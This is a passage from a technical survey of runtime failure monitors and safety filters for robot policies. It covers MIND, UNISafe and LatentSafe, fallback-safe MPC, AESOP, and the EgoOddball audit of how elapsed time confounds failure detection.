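The developers fit the weights w by logistic regression on labelled rollouts. They mark the onset of a failure as the earlier of two steps: the last time the robot dropped the object, and the step by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reached. They train the monitor to separate frames after onset from frames of successful attempts and leave out the frames before onset, whereas VLA-TuG does the reverse.

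The alarm threshold allows false alarms in 5% of the successful training rollouts. The score must stay above it for three frames in a row, so a single odd frame cannot trigger an alarm.

### The gripper that closed too early

The bowl example shows how MIND explains an alarm. The robot has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate, but the gripper closes before reaching the bowl. An observer could attribute this to the policy misjudging the bowl's position or deciding to close too soon. In MIND's record, the feature "gripper closing next" turns on while "gripper near bowl" is still off, and "bowl grasped" never turns on. MIND therefore reports an early decision to close the gripper.

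Because the score is linear, MIND can calculate how much each number contributed to the alarm:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here z̄ and s̄ are the averages over successful frames. If a running average is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6, and its weight is 2, it adds 1 to the score. MIND adds up the contributions for each concept, and a language model describes the largest ones in a short note.

In a recorded attempt at the bowl task, the alarm came at step 66, which was 32 steps after onset. The decision to close the gripper supplied 30% of the evidence. Another 32% came from the absence of features that are on in every ordinary frame, which is hard to interpret.

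The low recall requirement also weakens this kind of explanation. If "gripper near bowl" stays off, the policy may still have represented the bowl's position through unnamed features. On the physical robot, a linear classifier trained on the full activations could recover every concept on the list, including those without a named feature in MIND.

A "grasped" feature can also fire when the gripper is empty. On the physical robot, features for holding a lid fired briefly in attempts that never grasped it. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in which the gripper closes on nothing and the robot carries on as if it held the object. Some features fired strongly around these errors in different tasks and scenes but stayed weak in clean successes. Retraining the policy to suppress these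 features and strengthen those linked to success reduced the error rate by 21.7 percentage points on average. A monitor could use such features as a direct warning sign, although the paper used them only to change the policy.

MIND's explanations identified the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a fixed rule that used the same record identified it in 16. The developers attribute this to missing concepts for the stages that distinguish one failure from another.

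### Detection in simulation and on a robot

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares MIND with a monitor trained with the same labels that uses the full activations and their running averages.

| Setting | Full activations: AUROC | Named features: AUROC | Full activations: false alarms | Named features: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% | 3% |
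| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 | 7% | 5% |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 7% | 5% |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.988 | 0.991 | 6% | 3% |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.74 | 0.70 | 13% | 13% |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 13% | 0% |

The AUROCs are close throughout, so restricting the monitor to named features reduces accuracy only slightly. On π0.5 in simulation, MIND caught 99% of the failures, compared with 95%, and its median alarm came 10 steps after onset instead of 25. With 77 failures and 88 successes in the test, these differences amount to about three more failures caught and two fewer false alarms.

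MIND's figures for π0.5 in simulation come from a tree-based monitor rather than the linear score. The exact breakdown of the alarm into concepts does not apply to this monitor, and some of the gain may come from its greater flexibility.

The changes over time are useful for detection. Without the running averages and switching rate, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on OpenVLA's Object tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79 on its Goal tasks. Each of these tests had only 20 to 25 failures, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

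To check that MIND does not simply measure elapsed time, the developers tested a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt outlasts 95% of successful ones. Its median alarm came 49 to 158 steps after onset, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND. But that rule can raise an alarm only once the whole task is running late. A separate timer for each stage could, for example, raise an alarm if the robot had not grasped the bowl by the step at which 90% of successful attempts had done so. In many failures, this alarm would come exactly at onset, because the developers define onset the same way. The timer would require reliable detection of the grasp, and it would interrupt the 10% of successful attempts that are slowest to grasp the bowl.

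The physical robot failed 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and 14 of 22 attempts to stack cups. The main monitors' confidence intervals all included chance. For the stove task, MIND's interval ran from 0.44 to 0.95.

The developers had also specified several variants before fitting them. The best one for the stove task, which averages three scores, had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes. With so few successes, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 47%. Another variant had an AUROC of 0.68 and false alarms in 38% of successes. A different variant was best for the cups, so a designer could not have known which to choose.

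The developers attribute the weak results to the short record of each failure, since the operator stopped the robot soon after it went wrong. The small number of attempts does not seem to be the cause, because monitors trained on equally few OpenVLA rollouts still had median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00. If they are right, MIND works best after a failure has been visible for a while, when prevention is least likely.

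### Alarms after the failure has begun

On the stove task, the best variant raised its alarm a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator typically stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so the alarm came at roughly the time the failure began.

In simulation, the median alarms came 10 to 28 steps after onset, or 0.5 to 1.4 seconds at the physical robot's rate of 20 steps a second. An alarm this late can still help a robot that has missed a bowl, because the robot can open its gripper and try again.

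The delay from the visible mistake to the alarm may be longer than the delay from onset. If the gripper closes on nothing at step 20, but it takes until step 34 for 90% of successful attempts to have grasped the bowl, onset is at step 34. An alarm 10 steps after onset would then come 24 steps after the mistake.

Parts of MIND's design tend to make its alarms late. Its training leaves out the frames before onset, where early signs would be, and its longest running average covers 3.2 seconds at 20 steps a second. If a feature that has been on for that whole time suddenly turns off, the average takes 32 frames to fall by half, though the shorter averages react faster.

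The full-activation monitor raised alarms sooner on two of the three groups of OpenVLA tasks. In those groups, 29 to 38% of its alarms came before the onset of failure, compared with 7 to 21% for a variant of MIND that combines several scores. MIND's developers regard its smaller share of early alarms as a strength, because early alarms may reflect differences between episodes rather than the failure itself. But a correct early alarm is useful for preventing failures. On the Spatial tasks, both monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the earlier alarms did not come with more unnecessary interruptions.

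It is unclear how much earlier an internal monitor could raise an alarm. Mai and colleagues classified only about 1% of π0.5's features as predictive of future states or actions. But MIND's developers could read the direction of each of π0.5's next ten actions from its activations almost perfectly, so the activations do contain information about the next half-second of movement. Knowing that the gripper is about to close helps prevent a failure only if the monitor can also tell that the bowl is out of reach and the system can respond in time. MIND has no fallback, so its tests do not show how many failures an alarm could have prevented.

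## Fallbacks that act on an internal alarm

MIND and most of the other detectors described so far only raise an alarm and leave the response to the designer. Choosing a safe response can be harder than detecting the problem. An arm that freezes while tilting a full pan may still spill it, and a drone that shuts down its motors over a busy road creates a new danger. Some researchers have designed the alarm and the fallback together, so that the controller computes in advance which states it can still rescue the robot from.

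### States from which failure is unavoidable

A cart heading for a wall fails when it hits the wall, but the last chance to prevent the crash comes earlier, when the cart is just far enough away to brake. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes where that boundary lies. It starts from a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state z is a failure and positive otherwise. The value of a state is the worst margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

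V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z′ is the state that follows when the robot takes action a. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum ensures that a later recovery cannot cancel out a failure. If V(z) is negative, no action can prevent failure.

Suppose the cart's speed is measured in metres per step and can change by at most 1 each step, and the margin is its distance from the wall. At 5 metres from the wall and a speed of 3, braking takes the cart to 3 metres and then to 2, where it stops, so V is 2. At 2 metres and the same speed, braking takes it to 0 and then to −1, so V is −1 even though the current margin is 2. At this speed, the cart has to start braking at least 3 metres from the wall.

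A robot that works from camera images has no such simple state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies the same equation to the latent state of a world model. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies ℓ, and the world model predicts z′. In one experiment the latent state had 544 numbers, too many to solve the equation exactly, so the method uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to approximate V and learn a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.

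Later papers call this filter LatentSafe. At each step, it predicts the latent state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback policy's action for that step. Predicting one step ahead is enough because V already accounts for what can happen afterwards.

### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

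LatentSafe inherits the world model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose training data never included driving into one of two forbidden regions. When the world model predicted the result of entering that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe position, so a filter trained on such predictions would rate the action as safe. The paper's filter, UNISafe, counts unreliable predictions as failures.

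To find the unreliable predictions, they train an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car). Each takes the current latent state and the action and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty is a difference between two entropies:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

H is the Rényi entropy, a variant of entropy that has an exact formula in this case. If all five networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is 0, because the networks agree even though the outcome is noisy. If they predict five equally wide distributions that do not overlap, u is ln 5, or 1.61. The score therefore responds more to gaps in the training data than to ordinary randomness.

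A threshold ε then separates reliable predictions from unreliable ones, and the margin becomes

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the prediction leading to it was too uncertain. The value equation extends the unsafe region backwards to every state from which the robot cannot avoid one or the other. If nobody had recorded the cart within 1 metre of the wall, for example, it would have to start braking at 4 metres instead of 3. This is the main difference from an alarm on current uncertainty, which sounds only when the robot is already about to enter the unfamiliar region.

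UNISafe reads the latent state of its own world model rather than the hidden states of the policy it protects, so it can protect any policy, or even a human operator.

UNISafe sets the threshold ε from familiar trajectories. In the block task described below, at least 95% of these trajectories should have uncertainty above ε in no more than 5% of their steps. A normal 100-step attempt can therefore still contain five uncertain steps. This is acceptable because UNISafe overrides one step at a time and then returns control, which disrupts the task far less than a reset. The RESCUE study examines the harm done by unnecessary resets.

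The uncertainty term is most useful when examples of failure are scarce. With 1,000 expert trajectories and 50 random ones, the car's filter told safe states from unsafe ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for LatentSafe. With 500 random trajectories, both reached 0.97. Accuracy also depends on setting the threshold about right: in a version of the car task with no recorded failures, raising it by 0.3 cut balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71.

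### Pulling out a block in simulation

In a harder simulated task, a Franka robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ends up on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts. They tested the filters with two task policies, a Dreamer agent and a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations. They also tried a hard version of the task with different block sizes, weights and friction.

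An unfinished attempt is one that ran out of time without succeeding or failing. The last two columns give the share of the policy's actions that the filter overrode.

| Task policy and version | Failed: no filter | Failed: LatentSafe | Failed: UNISafe | Unfinished: no filter | Unfinished: UNISafe | Overridden: LatentSafe | Overridden: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, normal | 41% | 30% | 20% | 1% | 8% | 7% | 38% |
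| Diffusion, normal | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% | 9% | 38% |
| Dreamer, hard | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% | 16% | 40% |
| Diffusion, hard | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% | 6% | 22% |

UNISafe cut failures by roughly half or more in every row. LatentSafe helped the Dreamer agent, but the diffusion policy failed more often with it than with no filter. Seo and colleagues show an attempt at the hard version in which LatentSafe detected the danger too late and then made an abrupt movement that caused the failure.

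Preventing a failure does not always lead to a completed task. With the Dreamer agent in the normal version, UNISafe prevented 21 failures per 100 attempts, which became 14 more successes and 7 more unfinished attempts. With the diffusion policy, it prevented 29 failures but produced only 5 more successes, with 24 more attempts left unfinished. That result is good if a failure breaks something, but poor if someone only has to restack three blocks.

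The uncertainty measure affects this balance. When Seo and colleagues used a simpler ensemble variance that did not separate noise from lack of knowledge, the Dreamer agent failed slightly less often, in 18% of attempts. But the filter overrode 51% of its actions, and the agent did not finish 28% of attempts.

### Jenga with a physical arm

Seo and colleagues then used a physical Franka arm to play Jenga, in which a player pulls a block from a tower and places it on top without knocking the tower over. They trained the world model on recordings of 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. For the main test, they replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse, once with each filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a more cautious threshold.

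The published override rates are 0.19% for UNISafe and 0.08% for LatentSafe. These are probably fractions mislabeled as percentages, so the actual rates would be 19% and 8%. At the cameras' 15 frames per second, 0.19% would mean one overridden action every 35 seconds, which seems too infrequent to save almost every tower.

Every recording was a failure, so the replays do not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good attempt. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could tilt and pull out blocks with UNISafe running, and the filter intervened when the operator moved erratically. This suggests the filter is not too restrictive, but Seo and colleagues did not publish a false-alarm rate for it.

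### Agreement on a wrong prediction

The networks in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a test of UNISafe on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. The test included a slippery zone, absent from the training data, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's uncertainty hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they agreed on it. Value uncertainty had a similar weakness in the simulated robots with altered physics.

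*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes another way that disagreement can miss errors in Dreamer's world model. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about single steps, but not the error that builds up over a long series of predictions. Such a series tends to drift towards familiar latent states, where the networks agree, while the real environment goes somewhere else. This matters for UNISafe, which learns V from series of up to 30 predicted steps.

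Cao and Bansal's alternative is to measure latent surprise and act on it. The recent prediction errors ‖z − ẑ‖, which are the distances between the corrected latent state and the predicted one, determine a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction:

V̄ = min V(z) for all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When predictions are accurate, q is small and V̄ is close to V. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and q grew, so the fallback took over early enough to steer around the obstacle. But the method can react only after an error occurs, so it would not help if the first slip were already fatal.

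They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With delayed images or the wrong time scale in the world model, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any method, but it often stalled because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to the fallback. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more attempts, but it also left some unfinished because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

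Switching abruptly between two policies may contribute to such stalls. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes filters that change the proposed action only as much as safety requires and intervene more strongly as the robot approaches the boundary of the safe region.

In Cao and Bansal's hardware tests, an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. UNISafe took 17 milliseconds per step and their own filter took 40, both within the 67 milliseconds allowed by the robot's control rate. But when they replayed failed throws with images delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, the best rival filter rescued only half as many as theirs. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, which its ensemble recognised as unfamiliar.

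A latent filter also has the limitation seen with the CoinRun agent. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent representation. When they do, the filter must either block some safe actions or allow some dangerous ones.

### Keeping a recovery plan available

For drones and aircraft, engineers usually have equations of motion, so a controller can plan the recovery explicitly. Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) add a second plan that leads to a recovery set, a group of states where the robot can remain safe without its camera-based perception. For a drone, these might be states where it has landed in a field.

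At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same action. If an alarm sounds at the next step, the robot continues with the fallback plan it already has. That plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when the vision network fails, such as speed, and it allows for the vision errors expected in normal operation.

Maintaining this option changes how the robot behaves before any alarm. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. It slowed down and kept a landing on the near side possible until it found a plan that would get it safely across. A planner that looked for a fallback only after its vision had failed crash-landed on the road. (The fallback-safe drone had a perfect alarm in this test, so the comparison concerns only the planning.)

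A second simulation used a realistic alarm. An aircraft had to stay on a runway while a vision network estimated its position. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and its estimates became much worse in heavy rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The alarm score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error on the camera image. This is input-space detection, but the controller could use a score from a policy's activations instead.

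Most detectors in earlier sections use conformal calibration to limit false alarms, but Sinha and colleagues use it to limit missed faults because their safety guarantee requires an alarm no later than the first step with an excessive vision error. If A of the calibration runs contain such a fault, the chance of missing one in a new run is at most δ + 1/(A + 1), where the designer chooses δ. A limit of 5% requires at least 20 calibration runs with faults. The bound holds only if new runs come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration runs.

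The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. Even with a 5% limit on missed faults, the aircraft almost never stopped without a vision fault. With a 10% limit, it never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have failed, so up to a fifth of the stops were unnecessary, though the vision network may have been wrong in those runs too. The controller could not resume taxiing after a stop.

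### Allowing time for a slower check

A robot could make fewer unnecessary stops by checking whether an anomaly is dangerous, but the check takes time. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) designed a planner that accounts for this delay. Their system, AESOP, first uses a fast detector to compare the current scene with earlier ones. If the scene is unusual, a larger language model decides whether to continue or which recovery option to take.

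The fast detector uses a text description of the camera image, not the policy's internal activity. An object detector produces the description, and MPNet, a separate language model with 110 million parameters, converts it into an embedding. The detector raises an alarm if the embedding is too far from those of normal scenes. In tests on written scenarios, the threshold was the 95th percentile of normal scores, so about 5% of normal scenarios would trigger an alarm. That rate would be high if each alarm stopped the robot, but an alarm only starts the slower check.

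The robot must keep every option available while the language model decides, so AESOP requires all recovery plans to share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the model should take to answer. After an alarm, the robot follows these shared steps and branches off when the answer arrives.

At a speed of 3, the cart could stop within 3 metres, but if it has to wait two steps for an answer, it travels another 6 and needs 9 metres in all. At a speed of 2, with the same wait, it needs only 5. AESOP's drone tends to slow down after an alarm, which gives the language model more time.

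In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP reached the recovery area chosen by the language model every time. The 2023 planner, which does not allow for the waiting time, succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that looked for a route only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures do not measure whether the language model chose well. In a separate test with written scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

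On a physical drone's onboard computer, object detection took 25 milliseconds on average, embedding 28 and planning 23. Step-by-step reasoning took 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, both queried over a network. The simulation had assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, so its perfect recovery rate does not apply to GPT-4 with an 18.9-second delay. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would travel less than 4 metres in 1.5 seconds but 47 metres in 18.9. These delays are for 2024 models, and a designer using a newer model would have to measure K again.

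A designer could allow for an internal detector's delay in the same way. In simulation, MIND's median alarms came 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, so a recovery plan would have to remain possible for at least that long. This is easy for a hovering drone, which can wait 28 steps, but impossible for a robot that has already dropped a glass.

### Whether the fallback still works

A fallback that depends on the same model as the alarm can fail for the same reason. The aircraft avoids this because it can brake without its vision network. But UNISafe's fallback policy chooses its actions from the same latent state that triggered the alarm. If the camera image is too unfamiliar for the encoder, the latent state may be wrong, and the action that seems safest may be dangerous.

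Seo and colleagues therefore propose that the robot halt and ask for human help if the predicted result of the fallback action is also too uncertain. In the Jenga task, they changed the colour of the target block, and the uncertainty stayed low enough for the fallback to work. When they changed the scene much more, the robot halted. They show several such examples but do not report how often the check works.

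Halting is a safe fallback only if the robot can stay still without danger. An arm beside a Jenga tower usually can, but a fast-moving car or a drone in flight cannot. The check also relies on the same ensemble, so it would probably not have stopped the car in the slippery zone, where the networks agreed on the wrong speed.

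## EgoOddball: how much early warning is only elapsed time

A recovery plan is useful only if the alarm comes while the plan can still work. Most studies judge this from recorded rollouts, and the way they record them can make a detector look better than it is. In many tests, a rollout ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing robot continues to a step limit. Failures then last longer than successes, so any score that rises with time will separate the two. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a detector could score this way on published data.

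Others had already noticed the problem. SAFE's developers cut all rollouts of a task to the same length, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compared MIND with a timer. The audit adds a bound on the size of the effect and a clock that other researchers can run through their own code.

### A clock as a failure detector

Suppose every successful attempt ends at step 16 and every failed one runs to a limit of 48 steps. An alarm set to go off at step 24 would catch every failure and never interrupt a success, so its balanced accuracy would be 1 even though it uses no camera image, action or hidden state.

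These numbers come from one success and one failure of a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, in rollouts that Agia and colleagues released. In the full set of 20 rollouts, the successes lasted 12 to 24 steps and the failures 40 to 84. Li and colleagues tested a clock that raises an alarm after a fixed number of steps, which they set to 24 using ten other successes. It caught all ten failures and raised a false alarm in two of the ten successes.

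A timer is a reasonable monitor, because an operator knows how long an attempt has taken and it is sensible to stop a robot that has taken far longer than usual. But a timer is trivial to build and run, so a detector that reads thousands of activations should do better than a timer, or at least raise its alarm sooner.

### What duration alone can earn

Let F_S(τ) be the share of successes that last at most τ steps, and F_F(τ) the same share for failures. If a detector's alarm depends only on the step number, then

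balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + D⁺), where D⁺ = max_τ [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)]

The bound holds because such a detector must raise its first alarm at the same step τ in every rollout that lasts long enough. It catches the failures that last longer than τ, a share 1 − F_F(τ) of all failures, and raises no alarm on the successes that have ended by τ, a share F_S(τ) of all successes. The average of the two shares is ½[1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)], and maximizing it over τ gives the bound. If 90% of successes but only 20% of failures have ended by step 30, and no other step gives a larger gap, D⁺ is 0.7 and the bound is 0.85.

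Computing this limit requires only the lengths and outcomes of the rollouts. It uses the step that works best in hindsight, so a real clock may do worse. A high limit doesn't prove that a particular detector relies on duration, but it does mean that balanced accuracy alone cannot rule that out.

Li and colleagues computed the limit for 25 sets of rollouts released with FIPER, SAFE and Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' combination of STAC with a vision-language model. The limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of them, but 16 of those 21 come from two tasks, pushing the chair and pushing a T-shaped block (PushT). *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* took its rollouts for both from the Sentinel release. In the four sets with lower limits, most successful rollouts also ran to the step limit.

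The same confound exists in newer data. All 262 failures in *RESCUE* (2026) are 220-step timeouts, which is one reason *RESCUE* evaluates monitors by whether acting on their alarms helps.

A faster policy can make the problem worse. If successes get shorter while failures still run to the limit, F_S rises or stays the same at every step and F_F does not change, so D⁺ cannot fall.

FIPER's time-weighted accuracy offers some protection because it gives less credit for a detected failure the later the alarm comes. In the example with 16 and 48 steps, the last step has index 47, so an alarm at step 24 earns 1 − 24/47, or 0.49, for each failure. This lowers the clock's score from 1 to 0.74. An alarm at step 16, the earliest that avoids false alarms on all successes, would score 0.83.

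### The clock in FIPER's pipeline

Li and colleagues ran FIPER's own code on its released rollouts and reproduced its published results to within 0.05 on all five tasks. They then added a method whose score is the number of steps so far, using the same averaging windows, calibration rollouts, threshold types and choice of settings as for FIPER's scores. The "limit" columns show the best result that an alarm at a fixed step could achieve.

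| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Clock | Limit | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Clock | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.759 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.520 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.992 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.646 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.570 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

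The clock matched or exceeded FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on PushT, where every failed rollout ran to the 38-step limit. Both methods caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of the successes and the clock in 6%.

On the stacking task, the clock never raised an alarm because its threshold was too high. That was bad luck with the calibration, since duration separates successes from failures almost perfectly on this task. Li and colleagues also give figures for a simpler timer, set at the step by which 95% of the calibration successes had ended. On the stacking task, it caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 3.5% of the successes. The timer's balanced accuracy works out at 0.70, 0.98, 0.95, 0.85 and 1.00 on the five tasks, at least as high as FIPER's on each.

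FIPER may still detect more than elapsed time. With one common threshold setting, only 21% of its correct alarms on PushT and 3% on the stacking task came after 95% of the calibration successes had ended. The share was 70% on the chair task, but that task had only ten failures.

FIPER also holds up better on the time-weighted measure. The clock never significantly beat it, and was clearly worse on the block-stacking and rope-folding tasks. Li and colleagues had listed this in advance as a possible result that would favour the measure. The measure gives only partial protection, because a fixed alarm step chosen with hindsight would still beat FIPER on the stacking task and PushT. On the sorting task and PushT, FIPER scores only about 0.05 above the 0.5 that a detector would get by raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout.

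### Rollouts still running at the same step

A fairer test compares rollouts that have lasted equally long. Li and colleagues choose a step L, keep only the rollouts still running at that step, and check which have set off an alarm by then. The clock gives the same result for all these rollouts, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

At a quarter of the step limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.547 on the sorting task, 0.601 on stacking, 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on the rope task. Only the sorting and stacking results were distinguishable from chance. On PushT, FIPER did not beat chance at half or three-quarters of the limit either. Too few successful chair rollouts were still running to compute balanced accuracy for that task.

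These scores are low partly because the detector is evaluated early. If the robot drops a block at step 60, there may be nothing to detect at step 20. But by a later step, the quick successes have finished, so the detector has to tell failures from unusually slow successes. It would have to do the same on a robot in use, but the score depends on how many slow successes remain.

The choice of step can also change which detector looks best. On the sorting task, Li and colleagues ranked FIPER, four other detectors and the clock by balanced accuracy, first over full rollouts and then at the quarter mark. The order reversed for 14 of the 15 pairs, but without the clock the reversal was no longer statistically significant. They also chose a detector by its quarter-mark results on half of the sorting rollouts and tested it on the other half. This worked better than choosing by full rollouts, but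 no better than choosing after cutting every rollout to the length of the shortest, as SAFE does.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, independently found the same confound with a version of OpenVLA on simulated tabletop tasks. Successful rollouts took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones 28, and the step count alone gave an AUROC of 1.000. One of their detectors adds noise to the policy's hidden activations and measures how much the planned actions change. Its AUROC was also 1.000 over whole rollouts, but only 0.539 over the first five planning steps, which every rollout reached. The AUROC of a check on successive plans, like the one in VLA-FAIL, fell from 1.000 to 0.629.

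With only 14 failures among 500 rollouts, those early figures are too uncertain to show that the detectors had no information. Li, Tan and colleagues therefore added a distracting mug to the scene, which produced 51 failures. The activation and plan checks stayed at chance for the first seven planning steps, even among rollouts still running, but by about the twelfth step their AUROCs had reached 0.70 to 0.79. These signals therefore carried information beyond elapsed time, but only at about the point when a typical successful rollout on the unaltered tasks would be finishing. Rewording the instruction and measuring how much the actions changed gave a weak signal from the first step, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

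### Running totals in Sentinel

Sentinel's main alarm rule adds up a score over the rollout and compares the total with the final totals of successful calibration rollouts. Most such scores are never negative, so the total keeps growing even when the robot is doing well.

When Li and colleagues applied this rule to the clock, its balanced accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 on ten sets of PushT rollouts, while STAC's variants ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. A Mahalanobis distance on embeddings, available for six of the sets, did about as well as the clock, scoring between 0.93 and 1.00. At a quarter of the step limit, among rollouts still running, STAC fell to between 0.49 and 0.63.

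With the physical chair-pushing robot, the vision-language model GPT-4o scored 0.95 against the clock's 0.90, but 20 rollouts are too few to establish a difference. GPT-4o caught nine failures without a false alarm. However, every successful attempt had finished by step 24, and GPT-4o's correct alarms came at step 38 on average, so a timer would have given the same warning sooner for most of these failures.

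### The mix of tasks in SAFE's data

SAFE's practice of cutting rollouts to a common length matters a great deal. Li and colleagues checked it on the released rollouts of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, where every failure ran to the 104-step limit and no success did. A simple score based on the least likely action token so far had an AUROC of 0.88 on full rollouts and 0.63 on shortened ones. For a score based on token entropy, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.54.

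Shortening removes differences in length within a task but not between tasks. The clock's AUROC over all shortened rollouts was 0.587 instead of 0.5. In one task all 50 attempts failed, so even the shortest rollout ran to the limit and the clock gave those failures the highest scores in the data. Without that task, its AUROC was 0.45.

Knowing which task the robot is attempting is a much stronger cue. Suppose one task fails in 80% of attempts and another, equally common, fails in 20%. Scoring every attempt at the first task 1 and every attempt at the second 0 gives an AUROC of 0.80, but cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task. On the LIBERO-10 data, a reference that used only each task's failure rate, estimated from other rollouts, reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding elapsed time did not improve it.

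SAFE's trained detectors scored 0.90 and 0.93 with this policy on familiar tasks, so the task's identity could account for much of that result. Li and colleagues did not rerun those detectors, and the comparison is rough because they used all 500 rollouts instead of SAFE's test splits. The reference also needs labelled attempts at the same task, so it cannot directly explain SAFE's results on held-out tasks.

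SAFE's physical test had equal numbers of successes and failures for each task, so task identity could not help predict failure. SAFE did worst on held-out tasks in this test. The loss of that cue may be the reason, but more varied failures would explain the result equally well. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares each failure only with successes at the same task, and only up to the length of that task's shortest success, so neither task identity nor elapsed time can distinguish them.

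SAFE's release also includes a set of physical rollouts that all last 50 steps, so the clock scores an AUROC of 0.50 on them. SAFE's token scores, which need no training, did little better, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.54.

### Changing only the stopping rule

The re-analyses compare different tasks and policies, so Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the stopping rule on its own. They ran a fixed copy of the robot model GR00T N1.7 for 816 new episodes on four simulated tasks, and kept recording to the step limit even after the robot succeeded. They scored the same episodes twice, once at full length and once cut off at the first success.

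The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 on full-length episodes and 0.965 on episodes cut at success, where it caught every failure and raised false alarms in 7% of the successes. The robot's behaviour was identical in both cases. Li and colleagues had fixed this comparison in advance, unlike most of the re-analyses above. They acknowledge that the design nearly guarantees the result, since every failure runs to the limit and the threshold comes from the lengths of successes. The experiment had to establish that successes end well before the limit.

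The same episodes provide evidence that elapsed time is not the only useful signal. A score based on how far the camera image was from images of earlier successes had an AUROC of 0.731 among episodes still running at a quarter of the limit, and 0.759 among those still running at half. The analysis was exploratory, and only 81 successes were still running at the halfway point. It also leaves open whether the robot's joint positions and actions would have given the same warning without a camera.

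### What a camera image adds

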